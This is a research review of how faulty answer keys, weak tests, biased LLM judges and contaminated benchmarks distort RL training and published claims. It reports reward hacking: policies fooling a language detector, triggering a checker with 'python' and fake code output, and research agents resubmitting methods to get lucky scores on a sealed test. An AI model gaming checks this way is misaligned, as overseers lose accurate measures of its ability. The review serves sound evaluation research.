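When half the answer keys were wrong, none of the five modified algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested did much better than ordinary GRPO. One was a correction by Cai and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rate. The correction assumes that the verifier makes errors equally often on every question, which isn't true when the errors come from wrong keys.

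The losses in these studies differ less than their titles suggest. With half the keys wrong, the policies lost a little over three points on MATH-500, and Lv's policy lost 3.8 points with 40% of rewards reversed. The models and training set-ups differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the researchers disagree partly about how large a loss is tolerable. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because reversing the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer to it, while a wrong key rewards only one. More training can make up for much of the damage from random errors, but it also means more training on wrong keys.

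Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in BIRD, an existing dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is better evidence about ordinary data than the experiments with artificial errors, although most datasets probably have fewer errors than BIRD.

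### Errors the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues started with a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one error at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and ran the perfect checker alongside the flawed one to measure how many answers were correct.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on right answers |
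|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | slower improvement, mostly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | slower improvement |
| Rejects right answers written in English | much slower improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | fell to almost none |

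When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen got around it by answering in Chinese, and Olmo by inserting repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both policies still had to get the sums right to earn the reward.

When the checker accepted wrong answers, the effect depended on what else the policy did when it produced the trigger. With "Certainly", it started with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, while with "python" it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that 64.3% of answers were right with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker.

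Egashira and colleagues predict such effects by calculating a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under the perfect checker. Suppose a policy writes eight answers, four of them right, so that right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three answers contain "python" and only one of those is right, the conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33.

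They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative value tended to make the policy collapse, while those with a positive value usually made it level off. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training, because the policy got more reward for right answers.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In one comparison, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting only those on one side halved the range and lowered the initial error rate, but it led to worse results, perhaps because the policy learned to aim too high or too low. These experiments used artificial errors on one simple task, so they show that a verifier with few errors can ruin training, but not how often real verifiers do.

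### Leaky tests in a real suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in tests. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the additional ones. Each set of tests was used in five runs of 400 steps, with everything else kept the same. Zhang used the additional tests to score all the final comparisons.

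Before the main experiment, Zhang registered its design and set 1.5 points as the largest loss on new tasks at which the original tests would still count as harmless. The policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, although their training reward was 8.37 points higher. The loss on new tasks was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. On tasks that a check before training had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

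Some of those programs were correct and failed only because the additional tests contain faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests and judged 47.57% to be wrong, with a confidence interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Training two other small models gave shares of 45% and 63%.

The policy did not seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made most of the same errors. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. A bug that the tests miss in one task also rarely helps with another, unlike the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment.

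But training hardly improved these models. Both groups gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on another benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain. The experiment makes serious harm from these tests unlikely at this scale, but it provides little evidence about longer training or larger models.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Unlike MBPP's exercises, SWE-bench tasks come from real open-source software. Each task pairs a problem description with tests that programmers wrote for the fix they adopted. The model sees the description and the code but not the tests, and must write a fix that passes them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that engineers had already screened for faults.

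OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description left open, and in 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

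One task, for example, is to change how a tool called pylint draws diagrams. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which o3 had not solved consistently. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. Some of the other 362 may also have faults, but probably fewer have tests that reject right answers, since o3 solved those tasks consistently.

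OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited its 731 public tasks too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete fixes. This was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

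A model can pass a broken task. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but by the engineers' count only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memory of the original fix could explain others, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly specify, along with the correct software version in which it was introduced.

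### From faulty test sets to faulty training sets

The OpenAI audits cover test sets, where a faulty test gives a model the wrong score but doesn't change the model. High error rates in SWE-bench therefore don't show that any model has learned bad habits, but they are a reason to check training sets, because developers collect many of those from open-source projects in the same way. Before adding a task, developers usually check only that the original fix passes the tests and the unfixed code fails them.

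*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) audited SWE-Gym, one of these training sets. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for checks in the tests that a correct fix might fail. For each suspicious check, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable.

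By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks were faulty, or 55%. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks without knowing the verdicts and agreed that the description left the detail open in 33, so the true share of faulty tasks may be somewhat lower.

A model with 9 billion parameters attempted each task in a sample of the original tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved sometimes. When the researchers added the missing requirement to a task's description, the model solved the task about two more times out of eight on average. Many of the tasks that had looked too hard for the model had tests that checked for something the description left out.

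To find out whether such faults affect training, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each. The original and audited sets had similar average difficulty. The table gives the share of new tasks solved:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
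| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Each difference is slightly under two standard errors, but the average difference across both benchmarks is nearly three standard errors, and every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original tasks. This is the most direct evidence so far that faulty tests in a coding training set lower scores on new tasks. However, it comes from one small model, and the audit changed which tasks were in the set as well as removing faults. The benchmarks also have faulty tests, although the researchers used a revised version of SWE-bench Pro.

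Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but dropping them didn't help on average. GRPO gets no training signal when all the answers in a group receive the same reward, so a task that rejects every fix only wastes computing time. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved influenced the policy more. They made up 16.6% of the original set but 19.5% of the groups that gave a training signal.

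One of these tasks is to add a warning to the data-analysis library pandas. The task description doesn't specify the wording, but the tests require the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight answers in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because their wording differed. Training on this group therefore rewards the policy for guessing or remembering the wording.

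The audit also found that at least 26.1% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong fixes had no clear effect on scores, much as in Zhang's MBPP experiment. However, some wrong fixes also pass the tests in SWE-bench, so those scores could fail to reflect an improvement.

In the arithmetic experiments, accepting wrong answers did far more damage than rejecting right ones. The coding results suggest the opposite, perhaps because the policy could more easily avoid or exploit errors in arithmetic. There it could avoid rejections by changing its notation or language, but in coding it can't work out a function name that the description never gives. It could also earn a reward on every sum by writing "python", whereas a bug that passes one project's tests is seldom useful in another. If longer training uncovered a trick that worked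 across many test suites, the arithmetic experiments would probably be the better guide.

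## How flawed scores reach published conclusions

A paper's abstract may claim that a new method makes models better aligned when its results table shows only that a judge preferred one model's answers on 36% of prompts and another's on 30%. For the claim to follow, the six-point difference must be more than chance and must come from the method rather than from a different prompt or a badly run baseline. The judge's preferences must also track alignment. If the claim is about language models in general, the result shouldn't depend on one model family.

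### What papers claim from preference scores

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues cite the SimPO, Mixture-of-Agents, Dr. DPO and ORPO papers as examples of work whose abstracts base broad claims on preference scores. These claims include better instruction following, reasoning and writing, as well as less harm.

The same paper lists the evidence in the main text of 19 academic works on post-training. Eight relied on LLM judges alone: one of the nine from 2022 and 2023, and seven of the ten from 2024. The list covers only works that Feuer and colleagues happened to discuss, so it can't show how common the practice was in the field, and it leaves out experiments in appendices. Of the four examples, it lists SimPO and Mixture-of-Agents as relying on judges alone, but ORPO as having other tests in its main text.

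### The same models on SOS-Bench

To test such claims against known answers, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions. It gives separate scores for world knowledge (22,550 questions), instruction following (740) and safety (129,090). The published margins of error match those from pooling all the questions in a category, so large tests seem to dominate the scores. BBQ, a test of social bias, makes up 45% of the safety questions. The instruction-following score has a margin of about 3.5 points either way because it is based on so few questions, compared with half a point or less for the other two.

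For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained on datasets of different sizes. Larger datasets with more varied prompts led to higher scores in all three categories, especially instruction following. The method used to select the examples mattered less. Scores on Arena-Hard-Auto did not follow this pattern, so a team that looked only at that benchmark could easily have missed the benefit of more data.

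The evidence that variety in training data matters is weaker than the evidence on size. Feuer and colleagues conclude that general training beats specialist training even in the specialist's own subject. But a model trained on 860,000 mathematics examples scored 13.0 in mathematics, while two general models trained on 3 and 4 million examples scored 13.8 and 10.7. The general models' scores differ from the specialist's by at most 2.3 points, and they had far more data.

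The second comparison adds DPO, using about 60,000 pairs from a dataset called UltraFeedback. Each row names the dataset used for supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
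| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score in all three cases and more than doubled it in two. Its effects on the other scores in the table were much smaller. World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three cases, and safety rose substantially only for Magpie. Feuer and colleagues describe DPO as trading world knowledge for better safety and instruction following, but their table doesn't support the claim about instruction following. That score changed by +0.7, +1.9 and −2.0 points, all well within the margin of error.

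The scores conflict most clearly for Tulu without DPO and Magpie with DPO. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the Tulu model scores 4.3 and the Magpie model scores 40.8. But the Tulu model does better on all three ground-truth scores by more than the margin of error, though only barely on instruction following. Two research groups could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which of these models is better aligned, depending on which scores they used.

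An appendix compares five preference-optimisation methods on the UltraChat model. Their order on Arena-Hard-Auto is almost the reverse of their order on world knowledge and on instruction following, with a rank correlation of −0.9 in each case. IPO had the highest scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and safety but the lowest on world knowledge and instruction following. With only five methods, chance would produce a correlation this strong in either direction about one time in twelve.

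Some of these numbers are also uncertain in ways the margins don't capture. The appendix lists the UltraChat model's safety score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5, which would turn a gain of 0.6 points into a loss of 1.1. When Feuer and colleagues compared their UltraChat model with another group's model trained on the same data, the two scored 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench, a gap larger than any of DPO's effects on world knowledge. The fall in world knowledge is still fairly credible because it occurred with all three starting datasets and with four of the five methods. But all the experiments used the same preference data, so different preference data might have given a different result.

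The abstract of *Style Outweighs Substance* goes further than this evidence, saying that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. That conflicts with the moderate correlations the paper found between Arena-Hard-Auto and two ground-truth benchmarks. The training comparison supports the narrower claim that a large gain on Arena-Hard-Auto after preference optimisation is poor evidence of a gain on these other tests.

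### Whether world knowledge measures honesty

Feuer and colleagues define one model as more honest than another if and only if it does significantly better on the world-knowledge tests. They acknowledge that there is more to honesty, but argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. That argument supports treating knowledge as one part of honesty, but not using it as the measure of honesty.

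Suppose model A knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and confidently makes up the rest, while model B knows 50 and admits that it doesn't know the others. If a test gives credit only for right answers, A scores 60% or slightly more and B scores 50%. By the definition, A is therefore more honest, even though it made up 40 answers and B made up none. The definition also can't identify a model that knows the right answer and lies about it.

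The world-knowledge tests also include difficult mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. A fall of 1.8 points after DPO therefore means the model got somewhat fewer answers right, and is not evidence that it became more willing to deceive.

WMDP, one of SOS-Bench's safety tests, has a related problem. It asks about dangerous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model that had forgotten things would seem both less honest and more harmless. WMDP makes up under 3% of the safety questions, so the effect on the total is small. But calling accuracy "honesty" goes beyond what was measured, much as calling a win rate "better reasoning" does, and plainer names would make the benchmark's scores easier to trust.

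### Higher mathematics scores from random rewards

A claim that a model reasons better can be wrong even when an answer key decides the score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
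| The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer that the researchers had labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip, which gives the model no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. If a paper had tested a new reward on this model and found a gain of 20 points over the untrained model, readers might reasonably have credited the reward, but a control run with random rewards would have shown that they shouldn't. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues, who audited the coding tasks in SWE-Gym, compared models trained on different sets of tasks instead of relying on gains over the untrained model.

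The effect depends heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with every reward except the random one, which worked less consistently. The open model OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct answers, and its scores stayed roughly flat with random or wrong ones. Llama models mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues then re-tested two published training methods on ten models, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both matched the gains from rewarding correct answers on Qwen models but often produced no gain on other families. The original results may have been accurate for Qwen, but they didn't justify a conclusion about language models in general.

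### How random rewards can change a model

In GRPO, random rewards raise and lower the probability of any given answer equally often, so their effects should cancel. Where they don't, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the cap on how much one batch can change the policy. The cap typically lets a word's probability rise or fall by up to 20%.

Once a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect, but penalties can still lower it. The reverse is true once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. When rewards are random, the other effects cancel out, and these corrections pull the word back towards its starting probability.

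A word with a probability of 0.85 can't become 20% more likely, because its probability would then be 1.02, so it only gets upward corrections. A word with a probability of 0.5 can move past either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so it gets corrections in both directions. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already strongly favours.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the cap's effect in three ways. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed, so a single lucky run could have suggested that random rewards help even without the cap.

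Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to generate the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. The training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

To check whether code helped, the researchers made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

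Code doesn't explain the whole gain, though. If answers with and without code had stayed exactly as accurate as before, the increase in code would have given a score of

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

That is a gain of 10 points, just under half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The calculation is rough because the model may have used code on easier questions before training. But something else probably improved too, and Shao and colleagues mention that the trained models repeated themselves less. When they withheld the reward from answers with code, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500.

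### Memorised test questions

Another possibility is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions or answers during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models only the first part of each question. For example, when one question was cut off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word, including a condition about 2^24, and gave the right answer, 7.

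These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B when they saw the first 60% of each question:

| Test | Qwen: rest of question reproduced exactly | Qwen: right answer | Llama: rest of question reproduced exactly | Llama: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The model had probably seen the questions, since it reproduced half of the missing text. General skill at guessing how a question ends is an unlikely explanation, because the model scored near zero on LiveMathBench, which was released after it. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the ending of 20% of the questions from the 2024 AIME competition but none of those from 2025.

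This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was contaminated for Qwen, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Because the answers were often long decimals, the researchers gave partial reward for close answers. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of its 16 attempts from before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most slight gains, which faded on longer problems.

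The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the earlier gains. The arithmetic experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Calculating a long expression differs from solving a competition problem, and writing code without running it may help much less with the calculation. New competition problems of similar difficulty would be a better comparison.

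*Spurious Rewards* comes closest to making that comparison. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewarding wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This supports the contamination explanation, but each test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

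The two explanations are also compatible. The model already strongly favours a memorised answer, so the cap in GRPO would strengthen that answer just as it strengthens the use of code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this process inside the network and names layers that it says switch Qwen from reasoning to memory. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. But the model could also have improved on those questions by learning to use code or to present its answers properly, so this choice assumes part of the explanation.

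Shao and colleagues' own explanation has become more definite. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, but left the mechanism open. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to the cap and to habits such as writing code, and do not mention contamination. They also warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

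### What the untrained model could already do

A gain also depends on how well the researchers measured the starting score. Chatbots normally receive questions in a chat template, formatting that marks who is speaking. Wu and colleagues found that the official template considerably lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model that hasn't had the usual training on conversations. On MATH-500, training with random or wrong rewards mostly brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template.

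In Shao's study, the untrained model scored 49.4% on complete MATH-500 questions with the standard prompt. In Wu's, it gave the right answer to 63.8% of them without the template, although it saw only the first 80% of each question. Wu's check was more lenient because it only required the right answer to appear somewhere in the response. Even so, 49.4% was evidently far below the best the model could do before training.

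Changing the prompt can raise a score nearly as much as training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise it. In an accompanying post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that one irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default. A training method that makes a model less sensitive to its prompt is useful, but a paper is wrong to report the resulting gain as better reasoning.

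The chat template can affect other comparisons too. Feuer and colleagues tested the same trained version of Mistral-7B with three templates, and its LiveBench score was 14.1, 11.8 or 3.8 depending on the template. Two papers that use different templates for the same baseline could therefore report very different gains from the same method.

### From mislabelled answers to a claim about robustness

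The wrong answers in Shao's experiment show how a fault in one dataset can spread through later work. The researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept those that a checker had marked wrong. Training on these supposedly wrong answers raised the score by only five points less than training on correct ones.

After Zhu and Kang removed the mislabelled 16.4% of the dataset, they found a 9.0-point gap on MATH-500 between training on wrong and correct answers. Other researchers could easily read the original result as evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates bad data. According to Zhu and Kang, a growing literature implied that data quality matters less than the algorithm.

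The mislabelled answers probably don't account for the whole increase from five points to nine. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the loss was a little over three points when only half the keys were wrong. If the loss grows evenly from there as the share of wrong keys rises, having 16.4% correct answers in the data would reduce it by about two points. The two studies' different training settings could explain the rest. But the loss may not grow evenly. A direct test would be to train on the original and cleaned datasets with the same settings.

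Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid. This is fair for the claim that training on entirely wrong answers works nearly as well as training on correct ones. But the result for random rewards still holds, because a coin flip doesn't use the faulty labels. The gain from rewarding boxed answers, which Zhu and Kang themselves used as a baseline, also holds.

They also report that "random annotations" pushed the model's accuracy below its starting level. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' result, because the annotations were random numbers used as answer keys, whereas a coin flip rewards right and wrong answers at the same rate. With a random answer key, a policy earns almost no reward, and the answers that do earn one are nearly always wrong.

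Another of Zhu and Kang's tests shows why a higher score may not mean better reasoning. They gave each model several attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model when each had one attempt, but fell behind by up to 6.1 points when they had more. The model trained on correct answers stayed ahead of the untrained model however many attempts they had. A paper that reported only first attempts would have found an improvement from both kinds of training.

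## What keeps a score usable

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, counting several attempts showed a loss that was not visible from first attempts alone. Other remedies for a flawed score, besides adding a measure, include dividing the judging among several models, correcting the judge's errors statistically, and limiting what a paper may claim.

### Different judges for training, selection and reporting

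A team can use one judge for the reward, a second to choose the checkpoint, and a third, along with human raters, for the published result. The training judge is a poor choice for picking checkpoints because the policy has learned to score well with it. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. A team watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training, even in the runs where the panel's score levelled off.

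The second judge's score is unsuitable for publication because the team picked its highest value, which introduces the selection effect. Reporting the score of a third judge that wasn't used to make the choice avoids this.

The main drawback is the extra judging, although the self-internalisation gap can replace some of it. A small comparison before training can also rule out bad verifiers. On medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel 90.4% of the time, nearly as often as the much larger gpt-oss-120b (92.1%). Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed only 61.9% of the time, mostly because it accepted too much.

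Separate judges don't help if they share a weakness, as when adversarial answers written for one judge also fooled GPT-4.1.

### Judges from different model families

Using judges from several developers reduces the advantage that a judge gives to models trained on its own output, and shows whether a ranking depends on a single judge. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested this on written justifications for trading decisions by four models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges.

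Before collecting any scores, the researchers set rules for what they would publish. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At 0.4 or above, they could publish a ranking. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they could report only a finding about the method, and below 0.2 they would give no ranking. They also removed one judge at a time to see whether the order of the models changed.

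Overall agreement was 0.72, but agreement on one criterion, awareness of constraints, was only 0.20. Rankings by a single judge depended on which family the judge came from. The rules allowed a qualified claim about the top model and treated the lower places as ties.

However, agreement between families doesn't rule out a shared bias. The researchers planted 50 correct justifications of at most 60 tokens, and these scored 2.81 points lower than the ordinary ones on a five-point scale. If the panel's score is a plain average, all three judges must have marked the short answers down, because two judges alone could lower the average by at most 2.67 points. The rubric may explain some of the penalty if it rewarded coverage.

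### Ground-truth tests beside judged ones

A test with an answer key can expose a bias that all the judges share. The comparison on SOS-Bench did this by showing that preference optimisation raised Arena-Hard-Auto scores while world knowledge fell. Using an existing test of this kind takes little effort, but such tests cover only part of what people want from a chatbot.

Using several tests of the same ability is safer than relying on one. Kearns describes the principle of convergent validity, which is that different measures of one ability should largely agree. If a model improves on one mathematics benchmark but not on others, the gain probably comes from something specific to that benchmark, such as memorised questions.

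A model can also match an answer key for the wrong reason. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a judge must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's developers had inserted the errors, and the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any written reasoning was therefore correct in 99.7% of logs, while GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8%.

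Judges fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points. Two general-purpose models without this training lost at most 9. Xu and Gao recommend checking whether a cue in one part of the input is enough to predict the answer, and whether moving that cue lowers accuracy. These checks need no new labels, but someone has to think of the cue first.

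### Ranking models by how well they judge

AlignEval turns a judged benchmark into one with a fixed answer key. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) has each tested model compare pairs of existing answers and scores it by how often it agrees with verdicts already given by people or a strong model. No judge reads the tested model's own answers, so their length or formatting can't influence the score. Testing another model requires no new verdicts.

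AlignEval assumes that models that write better responses are also better judges. To test this, the researchers ranked 15 models in both roles, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts. When they combined AlignEval with the instruction-following test IFEval, the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 across 23 models.

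In 51% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58% of the AlpacaEval ones, GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The researchers discarded these comparisons, and without this filter the correlation between the two rankings was much lower. Using GPT-4o as the standard for both roles may also have inflated the correlation, since a model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would do well in both.

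AlignEval would probably be a poor target for training. A developer could train a model to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts without improving the model's own answers, much as the fine-tuned judges in Xu and Gao's study learned a cue instead of the task. Its correlations, like those of the older benchmarks, also come from comparing different models, not variants of one model.

### Sealed test sets

Developers never see the prompts in a sealed test set and can get only a few scores on it, which limits the selection effect. If they choose a candidate without using the sealed set and then score it there once, the expected error is zero, but taking the better of even two scores brings back some of the bias.

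A test set with hidden prompts also needs a limit on the number of times it can be scored. Anthropic's research agents never saw their test questions, yet some of them resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Someone outside the team needs to run the test set and replace it from time to time. Its judge must be different from the one that supplied the reward, because tricks the policy learned against that judge also work on new prompts.

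A judge's own instructions need fresh test cases too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge using ten cases, and it came to fit those ten rather than human judgment in general. In the same project, an automatic optimiser found keywords that a judge responded to, and the score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. On the scoreboard, this looked the same as a real improvement.

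### Correcting the score of an imperfect judge

If people can tell right answers from wrong ones but can't label thousands of them, a small labelled sample may be enough to correct the judge's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). The formula that corrects a noisy reward then corrects the benchmark score too:

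true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose people label 100 answers as right and 100 as wrong, and the judge accepts 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of a model's answers in the full test, the model's corrected score is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. A second model that is right 60% of the time would get a raw score of 66%, so the judge reduces a ten-point difference between the two models to six points.

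Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the uncertainty. For *n* judged answers and a human-labelled sample with *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong answers, the standard error is about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁) / (TPR − FPR)

where *p* is the observed rate and θ the corrected one. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the 95% interval in this example is 50% plus or minus 8.9 points. If the 200 labelled answers were a random sample of the model's output, simply reporting the share that people marked right would give a narrower interval, of 6.9 points either way.

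PPI++, another correction, avoids this problem by starting from the human labels:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled ones)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is simply the human average. These are the margins for a model that is right half the time, with 200 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts:

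| Method | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30 | TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±8.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | ±3.0 points |

If the judge is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, it must be correct more than about 85% of the time for the formula to do better than the human labels alone.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. For example, the limit might be 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a hypothetical judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. A model exactly at the limit would have 30% of its answers flagged. To keep the risk of passing an unsafe model at 5%, the test passes a model only if less than about 25% of its answers are flagged, which corresponds to a true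 failure rate of 18.8%.

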